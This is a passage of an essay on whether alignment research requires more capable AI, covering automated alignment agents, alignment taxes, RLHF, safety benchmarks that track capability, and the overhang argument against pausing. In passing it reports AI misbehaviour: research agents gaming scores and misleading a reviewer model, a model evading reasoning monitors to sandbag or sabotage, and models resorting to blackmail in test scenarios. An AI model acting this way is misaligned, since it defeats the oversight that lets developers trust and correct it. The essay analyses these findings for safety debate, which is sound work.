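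But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result somewhat. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both worked mainly by training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Much of the agents' advantage there probably came from refining the idea rather than from having a better one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

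The fixes may also have weakened general abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly did so, but they used so few test questions that they could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with the fixes for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of these drops was statistically clear by itself, but all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance.

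The experiment closest to the actual plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought its score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for one step of that plan, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 (156 versus 158 on a general capability index), the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

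Smaller results support the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported that an agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules) with little human help. All three projects came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so replications by independent teams would be useful.

These results are evidence both for and against the necessity claim. They show that capability gains since 2022 have made a new way of doing alignment research possible. But the models that did this work already exist, and developers could run many more copies of them without training anything stronger. To justify training the next generation of models, a developer has to argue that they would do the research much faster or could do research that today's models can't.

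### When a stronger model saves time

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose solving alignment takes another 100 units of work. People using today's models complete 20 units a year, and with the next generation they would complete 50. Building that generation takes one year, during which work continues at 20 units a year.

If developers stop making AI more capable now, researchers finish the 100 units of work at 20 units a year, which takes 5 years. If developers continue for one more year first, researchers finish 20 units in that year and the remaining 80 at 50 units a year, which takes another 1.6 years, for a total of 2.6 years.

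This assumes that the stronger model leaves the amount of work unchanged, but it might fail in new ways that the research would also have to cover.

| Choice | Total work (units) | Calculation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 100 | 100 / 20 | 5.0 |
| Advance for one year | 100 | 1 + 80 / 50 | 2.6 |
| Advance for one year | 160 | 1 + 140 / 50 | 3.8 |
| Advance for one year | 220 | 1 + 200 / 50 | 5.0 |
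| Advance for one year | 300 | 1 + 280 / 50 | 6.6 |

At 220 units the advantage is gone, and above that the stronger model makes the wait longer. The case for advancing therefore depends on how much a stronger model would speed up the research and how much more research it would require. Nobody has measured either well. The 2026 experiments show that agents can search quickly for fixes to known failures, but they don't show how much a stronger model would speed up alignment research as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues expect the work to grow, because a more capable model has more ways to be misaligned and some of them are harder to detect.

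Even in the favourable case, more capable AI isn't necessary, because researchers who stop building it now still finish the alignment research, but 2.4 years later. It would be necessary only if today's researchers and models could not complete some of the 100 units however long they worked. If 30 units were like that, stopping permanently would leave those 30 undone.

The example also assumes that developers stop after one step. If they build another generation, the amount of work may rise again before anyone has finished it, and the calculation has to be redone with new numbers.

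### Whether people can check the work

The plan saves human effort only if checking alignment research is easier than doing it. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. There is also some evidence that models can help with the checking. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied criticisms.

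Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will hold for the parts of alignment research that matter most. Judging what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model shows about a large one is much harder than checking that a program runs, because there is no agreed test for a correct answer and human judgement may be wrong in systematic ways. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but developers might discover a mistake about whether an AI system is safe only after they have deployed it.

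They also worry about how people will add up the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that you think there is an even chance that the next model is scheming, and you then read ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming drops to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, and the probability is still about 33%. Treating the papers as independent could therefore make the overall conclusion badly overconfident, even if every paper is sound by its own standards.

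If people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal from an AI, they cannot recognise one from a person either, so avoiding automation doesn't solve the problem. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the errors that survive are the ones those judges miss. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and they can produce far more research than anyone has time to read. AI systems may also eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

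There are two main ideas for training agents to do such tasks well. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody could directly measure whether it had. Or they could use scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for instance by debating each other or splitting a question into simpler ones. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the simpler questions will still be matters of judgement, and existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

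The experiments so far don't settle whether alignment research needs more capable AI, because the researchers chose problems that avoid the question. They used benchmarks to decide whether a method worked, so nobody had to judge a difficult argument. Chen and colleagues first published their work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then replaced "reliably" in the title with the narrower "well-characterized". They acknowledge that agents have no target to optimize for when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and those are the failures most likely to matter in a more capable model.

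This is also a reason to doubt that the plan needs more capability. If it lacks reliable ways to judge research, a more capable model will produce more work for people to judge. That model might also be better at checking research, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust its checks.

### Whether developers can trust the researcher

Under the plan, developers would also leave safety research to a model whose alignment is in doubt. A model with hidden goals could sabotage the work or pass the same goals on to its successor. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned. In that case, developers would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely get help from AI.

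The usual reply is that a research assistant only has to produce useful ideas often enough, in a form that people can check, and that it can do this without unrestricted internet access or complete alignment. Today's models do this for well-defined tasks, and as far as anyone knows they can't overpower humanity. Nobody knows whether a model good enough for the hardest parts of the research would still be safe to use.

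Current agents already misbehave in small ways. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). They excluded these cases, and none became a method they reported. Mostly the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. That reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating it caught. The researchers also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

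In the April experiment, the agents found shortcuts that the researchers had not foreseen. One ignored the weak teacher because the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. The researchers caught this easily, since they knew what a legitimate solution had to look like, and disqualified the entry.

It is harder to establish in advance that a model is trustworthy. In September 2026, after reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The first step of the plan depends on such audits. Using a weaker but better understood model, as in the experiment with Sonnet 5, reduces the risk of undetected misalignment, and developers can do that without advancing the frontier.

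### Work that more researchers cannot speed up

A thousand copies of a model can run a thousand experiments at once, but they cannot work in parallel on the steps of an argument when each step depends on the one before. One alignment researcher illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. If someone completes all 900 years of parallel work in a way that also brings AGI two years closer, the four long pieces will not be finished in time.

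On this view, the serial work is mostly conceptual. Scientists have often needed years to find the right way of thinking about a problem, and sometimes only a new generation has abandoned the wrong one. The researcher thinks alignment needs several such changes in thinking, and that this serial work, rather than the parallel work, is the bottleneck.

Serial work reduces the time saved in the earlier illustration. Suppose some of the 100 units form a chain of steps that takes four years no matter who does it. Stopping now still takes five years, but advancing first takes four years instead of 2.6, so the stronger model saves one year instead of 2.4. If the chain takes five years, the stronger model saves no time.

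The 2026 results are almost all about parallel work. The agents tried many short experiments, mostly variations on known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used a single approach that built on published work from 2023. When the researchers removed the agents' survey of earlier literature, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run. These results don't show that current agents can produce the new concepts that serial work requires.

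However, AI systems think faster than people as well as adding workers, so a chain of reasoning that takes a person 25 years might take a much faster system only a few. This seems to me the best answer to the toy model. It is also an argument for more capable AI, because a system would have to be very good to do that kind of thinking. Faster thinking doesn't speed up steps that are slow for other reasons. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a faster researcher would still have to wait for the experiment to finish.

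### The same help for capability research

A model that can do alignment research can probably do capability research as well, since both consist largely of writing code, training models and interpreting the results. Developers already report that AI does a growing share of this work. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the speedup gives alignment research no advantage over capability research.

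Suppose alignment needs 100 more units of work, capability research needs 60 more to produce a dangerous system, and both advance by 20 units a year. The dangerous system arrives after three years and the alignment solution after five. Now suppose AI triples both rates. The dangerous system arrives after one year and the solution after about 1.7. The solution still comes after the dangerous system, and people have less time to notice and respond.

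Automation could favour alignment if capability research depends more on scarce computer chips and alignment research more on ideas. But it may instead favour capabilities, because capability researchers can usually measure quickly whether a change worked, which suits automated search, while many questions in alignment have no such measure. Chen and colleagues say their approach could fail if this makes alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

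Developers could also give alignment more of the AI labour, for example by delaying the use of a new model to build its successor. In the illustration, the tripled workforce completes 120 units a year, and the two kinds of research finish together only if alignment receives 75 of them, or about 63%. For comparison, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power.

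## Whether safety work can be separated from capability work

Alignment research often makes models more capable too, which reduces the benefit of giving it a larger share of the available labour. A method that gets a model to do what its users want usually makes the model more useful, and a more useful model attracts the customers and investors who pay for its successor. A developer worried about the race to build more capable AI may therefore speed it up by working hard on alignment.

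### Alignment taxes and capability externalities

An *alignment tax* is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system aligned. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, while an aligned system loses all of its performance if the tax is at its maximum. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* distinguishes lost performance, the cost of the alignment work (salaries, computing power, payments to human raters), and the delay before release.

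Lost performance is the easiest of these to define. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, compares a model's reasoning score before safety training, *J*₀, with its score afterwards, *J*₁. The tax is *J*₀ − *J*₁ if the score fell, and zero otherwise. Without that floor, a higher score after training would make the tax negative.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a customer gives a model 100 tasks. The model can do all 100, but it does what the customer meant on only 40. After alignment training, it can do only 95, but it does what the customer meant on 80. The alignment tax is 5 tasks if you measure ability, but −40 if you measure what the customer gets. Even a developer with no interest in safety would pay for the training, unless it cost more than the 40 extra tasks are worth.

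A *capability externality* is a gain in capabilities that results from safety work. It differs from a negative tax because the tax compares two versions of one model, while the externality compares the world in which researchers did the work with the world in which they didn't. In the example, the model's ability fell slightly, but the externality may still be big if sales of the aligned version pay for a much larger model next year. It is small if someone else would soon have found the same method.

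### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions and train it towards the highly rated ones. He expected this to fail eventually, since people can't judge everything a very capable system does. But most researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version was impractical, and he wanted to get it working so they could move on to the harder problems. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes his later description of it as a "basic solution" for that purpose.

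Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3. Predicting text is not the same as doing what a user asks. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help close that gap, in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. This used about 33,000 prompts.
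3. The first model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to get higher scores from the reward model.

The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to answers from the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers were supposed to use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% compared with 41%).

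This made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They removed most of it by mixing in further training on GPT-3's original kind of data, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. Overall, the training slightly lowered performance on academic tests but made the model much better for anyone who wanted to use it.

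OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in November 2022. Two months later, Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the method wasn't very important commercially, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF anyway. He also thought that it made models more useful without adding much to the capabilities that make them dangerous. In a note he added later, he guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

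A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant anyone could try, at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. He found the $10 billion figure implausible until he learned that the critic was counting all AI investment, some $200–500 billion a year, of which an increase of 2–5% seemed reasonable to him.

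By the end, their positions were fairly close. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. But he worried more about the number of companies entering the race, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture well.

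They also disagreed about whether imitation would have been enough. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, started threatening and insulting users in early 2023, the critic took it as evidence that a chat model without RLHF was commercially unviable, which would mean RLHF had mattered a great deal. But the critic's argument relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

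Christiano also conceded that most of the research meant to build on RLHF, such as debate between models, had not worked well on GPT-3. He had expected it to work on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. He considered this the most compelling argument that the early RLHF work had made little difference, because safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods suited to smaller models. On this account, the externality came before much of the intended safety benefit, which required more capable models.

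I think the critic was right that RLHF removed a commercial obstacle, and Christiano was probably right that someone else would soon have removed it. Even if an alignment method is useful and would have been developed anyway, it can still bring forward the competition it was meant to make safer.

### When the tax is positive

Other safety training reduces performance in ways that customers do notice. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models trained first to reason at length and then to refuse harmful requests. The reasoning training raised the models' harmfulness score by 43.7%. The safety training then brought the score back down but made the models' reasoning less accurate.

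The size of the tax depends on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes part of it to safety examples written by people or by other models, and proposes rewriting them to resemble what the model itself would produce. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's original training data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and reduces performance only slightly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

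According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, Christiano distinguishes finding ways to pay the tax from finding ways to reduce it. Reducing it seems safer when developers compete, since nobody has to make a sacrifice. But research that reduces the tax also makes safe models better products, so it is the most likely to advance capabilities as a side effect.

### Safety scores that follow capabilities

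If safety and capabilities are this closely connected, a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. Each model's value on this combination, which accounted for about 70% of the variation, was its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order. They set the direction of every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

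| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, for research on oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering graduate science questions, for research on oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
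| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% to −53.0% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first five tests in the table are capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked capabilities.

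Sometimes a safety measure tracks capability because of how it is calculated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also includes a term that depends on accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, this term is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model is right. If two models are perfectly calibrated, one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.09 and one that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though it isn't. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% when the accuracy term was removed.

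These results show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, but that doesn't mean work to raise a safety score also raises capabilities. A property that correlates highly with capabilities can still be important. Ren and colleagues suggest that such a property will probably improve as models do, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that scale won't fix. They go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is counterproductive. Their alignment benchmarks measured whether people like a model's answers, which is weak evidence of what the model would do when nobody checks.

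The models they tested are now old, but later studies have found much the same pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to each other, though the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

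In one widely used bias test, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on this test correlated more with reasoning than with results on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this test is often the only one for which developers report bias results on new commercial models.

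Safety is also not a single quality, even when benchmarks that track capabilities are excluded. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared the benchmarks that had not tracked capabilities in Ren and colleagues' data and found that, apart from the three jailbreak tests, many were barely related to one another. A developer's model can therefore do well on one and badly on another, and a single safety score would not show this.

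### Understanding a value and acting on it

In *Safetywashing*, more capable models were better at recognising what is right, but they also flattered users more and did more harm in games.

A gain in AI capabilities solved a real part of the alignment problem without any safety research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could get AI to understand human values at all. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated games, which contain no human values to pick up. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a working grasp of words such as "helpful" and "harmless". Anthropic can give Claude a set of written principles only because Claude understands what they mean.

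*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured what a model believes separately from what it says under pressure. Across 27 models, factual accuracy was strongly correlated with training compute (87.3%), but larger models still lied when given a reason to. No model in the main comparison was honest in more than 46% of cases. A model has to know the truth to lie about it, so greater knowledge makes honesty and deception equally possible.

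Studies of how models behave have found no consistent relation between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested whether models would use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour as agents. Models that knew more completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). When the study added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation between knowledge and safety weakened to −0.16, but there are too few data to tell whether the relation really changed.

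Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This evidence is only observational and covers few models from each developer, but it suggests that behaviour depends a good deal on how a developer trains its models. If so, developers can't count on a more capable model to behave better, but they needn't assume it will behave worse.

### Better behaviour and less readable reasoning

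OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows both effects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It stayed within its authorised scope more reliably and resisted jailbreaks better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour.

The same document reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability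 "substantial" and reports it for outputs of most lengths.

In most of these tests OpenAI asked for evasion, and it found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. So the finding shows that Astra can evade monitoring, not that it tends to. But it makes the good results harder to trust. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days later, OpenAI stressed that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because models can recognise tests. If a model behaves better on tests while its reasoning reveals less, developers have less evidence about why.

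Commercial pressure could make models' reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design in which data passes through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed did not necessarily blame the design for Astra's results, but they feared that rivals would copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's researchers knew of the risk. Gizmodo noted that several of them had described readable reasoning as valuable but "fragile" in a paper they co-wrote in 2025.

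### What customers pay for

Customers will pay for safety if failures hurt them and they can tell which model fails less. Following instructions and not making things up both meet these conditions. So does resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. A company won't give an agent access to its email if strangers can take control of the agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests while handling harmful ones more safely. Those two goals conflicted strongly in the models that Desai and colleagues tested, so improving on both took work, and customers had reason to want the improvement.

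Customers have little reason to pay for safety work that prevents harm to other people. Someone who asks for help with a cyberattack doesn't want a refusal, and the victim isn't the one buying the model. Users may even prefer some failures, such as flattery. Customers also can't pay extra for safety properties they can't observe. A model that is secretly pursuing its own goals may work as well for years as one that isn't, so research on telling them apart adds nothing to the product. Customers get some value from being able to read a model's reasoning, but probably not enough to choose that model over a cheaper or faster one.

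Developers do pay for some of this anyway. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misalignment whenever outside customers have it use tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It modelled this monitoring on a system for internal use, where it had tightened its controls after the break-in at Hugging Face. A bad enough incident can evidently make a developer pay for safety measures that its customers didn't ask for. But Leike warned that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford large alignment taxes, and a company that pays voluntarily may stop when a rival doesn't pay.

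Safety work can be separated from capability work to some extent, but market incentives favor the safety work that does the most to speed up the race. That work gets done whether or not anyone is worried about alignment, because it makes models better products. Research on hidden goals and readable reasoning speeds up the race less, but it depends on developers' willingness to accept the burden. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, responded to Astra by urging Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, because even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". Such a standard would place the burden on every developer, so none would lose ground to its rivals by accepting it.

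## Whether extra time would help alignment

Extra time would help alignment if researchers already have enough to study, because a slowdown would give them longer to study it before more dangerous systems arrive. If they were waiting for stronger models, a slowdown would delay alignment too, and the extra time would be worth little. One way to test the claim that alignment requires more capable AI is therefore to ask what researchers would do with another year or two and no better models.

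### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei compares the models of 2023 to bacteria and thinks a pause made little sense then, but he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work would be valuable now. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that counts as a critical level, one or two extra years would give researchers two to five times as long to prepare.

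The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants developers to use the extra time to improve their "operational excellence" (carrying out known safety measures carefully), work on alignment and interpretability, and test models for longer. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he admitted Anthropic's incidents came partly from broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out. Finding such environments takes staff and patience, but not a more capable model. Amodei also wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, so interpretability researchers have plenty left to do.

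On this view, alignment researchers needed more capable AI in 2023 to make much progress, but in 2026 they no longer do. They may still need stronger models later to finish the job, but that is no reason to hurry to build them now.

A critic can reply that developers could have used the same reasoning to continue at every earlier date, since there has always been a stronger model to look forward to. In 2029, someone could say that the models of 2026 were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. In 2022, before ChatGPT, a commenter on *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* wrote that the argument for more capabilities might once have been stronger, but that existing language models already gave researchers a lot to do.

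Amodei's own record gives the critic some support. In April 2025, he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI progress could not be stopped but could be steered. According to notes on the same essay, he hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give interpretability an extra one or two years to mature. He therefore saw a use for extra time well over a year before he asked companies to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind in 2026, the acceleration of AI research and the break-in at Hugging Face, and neither implies that models had only just become worth studying.

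But the critic's reply doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about 2023. Models can be too weak to study at one date and capable enough at another, and the 521 pieces of safety research suggest that something did change around 2023. The argument would be an excuse if there were no point at which it stopped applying. Amodei has now given such a point by naming behaviours, such as deception and cyberattacks, that models had to be capable of before more time was useful. A developer who makes the argument again should have to say which important experiment researchers can't do with existing models.

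### The overhang argument

Even if researchers can use the time, a slowdown might make AI more dangerous later. An *overhang* is computing power or ideas that accumulate during a slowdown and allow a fast jump when it ends. The argument has four premises:

1. During a slowdown, manufacturers keep making more and better chips, and researchers keep finding better methods.
2. When the slowdown ends, developers can quickly turn these into more capable models.
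3. The slowdown ends suddenly.
4. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years, because people have less time with each intermediate level of capability.

It follows that steady progress is safer than a pause followed by a jump.

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, made this argument in 2023 as part of a wider case that a pause would backfire. She expected a pause to limit alignment researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, make a fast jump in capabilities more likely, and push capability research underground or to countries with looser rules. She emphasised that researchers improve their methods by trying them on real systems. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and she thought their theories and toy experiments had achieved little.

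That history is better evidence against pausing in 2019 than in 2023. During a 2023 pause, researchers could have studied GPT-4, which would have given them far more feedback than they had before 2020. Belrose's point about testing has also weakened as models have improved, for the reasons Amodei gives, but her point about a later jump doesn't depend on how good today's models are.

The argument can also support speeding up. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) lists several versions she had heard. One is that faster work now makes later progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more than the total time available. Another is that people do safety work best just before they build dangerous AI, so developers should get as close to it as possible and then stop. Amodei's position is fairly close to the second, except that he wants to slow down instead of stopping.

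### Capability research while it is slow

Kaj Sotala, a former AI strategy researcher, defended a version of this view in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*. He had given up that research because everything kept depending on what AGI would look like, which nobody knew. He thought capability research would help people find out, and he expected it to go more slowly in 2022 than later, when researchers would have more computing power and a better understanding of the brain. Doing it early would therefore give alignment researchers a longer period in which they could see what kind of AI they had to align.

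One of Sotala's examples was InstructGPT, which answered questions on unfamiliar topics with confident nonsense, like a student bluffing in an exam. He thought each new model would add only a small insight into deception, but that together these insights might be enough.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that this works only if more capability research now makes the arrival of AGI more gradual. If it just brings AGI forward by some number of years, he argued, the effect is the same as putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for that many years, which is plainly worse than letting them work. He agreed that some important research would be possible only when AGI was closer, but thought some useful work could be done before then.

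Byrnes also doubted that progress would become more gradual, because he saw no large bottleneck other than capability research itself. In his view, computers were already good enough to run superhuman AI, and people only lacked the right algorithms. Hurrying could therefore not prevent a hardware overhang, he thought, because one already existed. He counted neuroscience as capability research if understanding the brain helps people invent those algorithms. He added that alignment researchers can do the most good by working out which kinds of AI to build, and that this helps only if they finish before someone builds the wrong kind.

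Another commenter illustrated the disagreement with invented numbers, comparing 10 years of alignment work, with access to the type of AI that matters only in the last 2, to 6 years with access throughout. Suppose a year without access is worth a fraction *v* of a year with it. The longer period is then worth 8*v* + 2 and the shorter one 6, so they are equal when *v* is ½. In this example, hurrying makes sense only if a year of research without access is worth less than half as much as a year with it. Sotala and Byrnes therefore have to disagree about how much research without access is worth.

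I think Byrnes was right about the structure of the argument, but his guess about hardware looks doubtful for the models companies have built since, which have needed far more computing power. Sotala's argument is also out of date. He wanted people to do capability research while it was slow, but Amodei reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it helps build its own successors. Researchers also already have access to the type of AI that may lead to AGI, so even by Sotala's argument, an extra year now would have its full value for alignment research.

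### Do chips and ideas keep accumulating?

The size of the jump after a slowdown depends on what continues during it. Suppose developers normally use 4 times as much computing power each year to train their largest models, and better methods make that computing power 3 times as effective each year. Together, these amount to a 12-fold improvement each year. Now suppose developers stop training larger models for two years. The table shows what they could do at the end of that period if they could use everything that had accumulated.

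| What happens during the two years | Possible jump | Equivalent in normal progress | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and methods grow as before | 144-fold | 2.0 years | None |
| Computing power grows as before, methods stop improving | 16-fold | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Computing power grows 2-fold a year, methods 1.5-fold | 9-fold | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Neither grows | None | None | 2.0 years |

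In the top row, researchers get two more years with today's models but lose two years with their successors, while in the bottom row they get the extra two years without losing anything.

These figures are upper limits, because developers also learn by building each model. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman, points out that a very large training run would go better for a developer that had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investment and talented staff, and help with research. A developer that stopped would miss all of this, so it probably couldn't return fully to the old trend, though Stein-Perlman doesn't know how far short it would fall.

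Chip production could slow down as well. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only one for Google's specialised AI chips, so a pause would give manufacturers less reason to improve them. It might also scare off investors. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) opposes a pause for almost the opposite reason to Belrose. Wolajacy argues that progress depends on slow improvements in chips and on huge investment, which will be hard to restart once it loses momentum. A pause would then lead to an "AI winter" instead of a jump. Opponents of a pause therefore can't raise both objections to the same pause.

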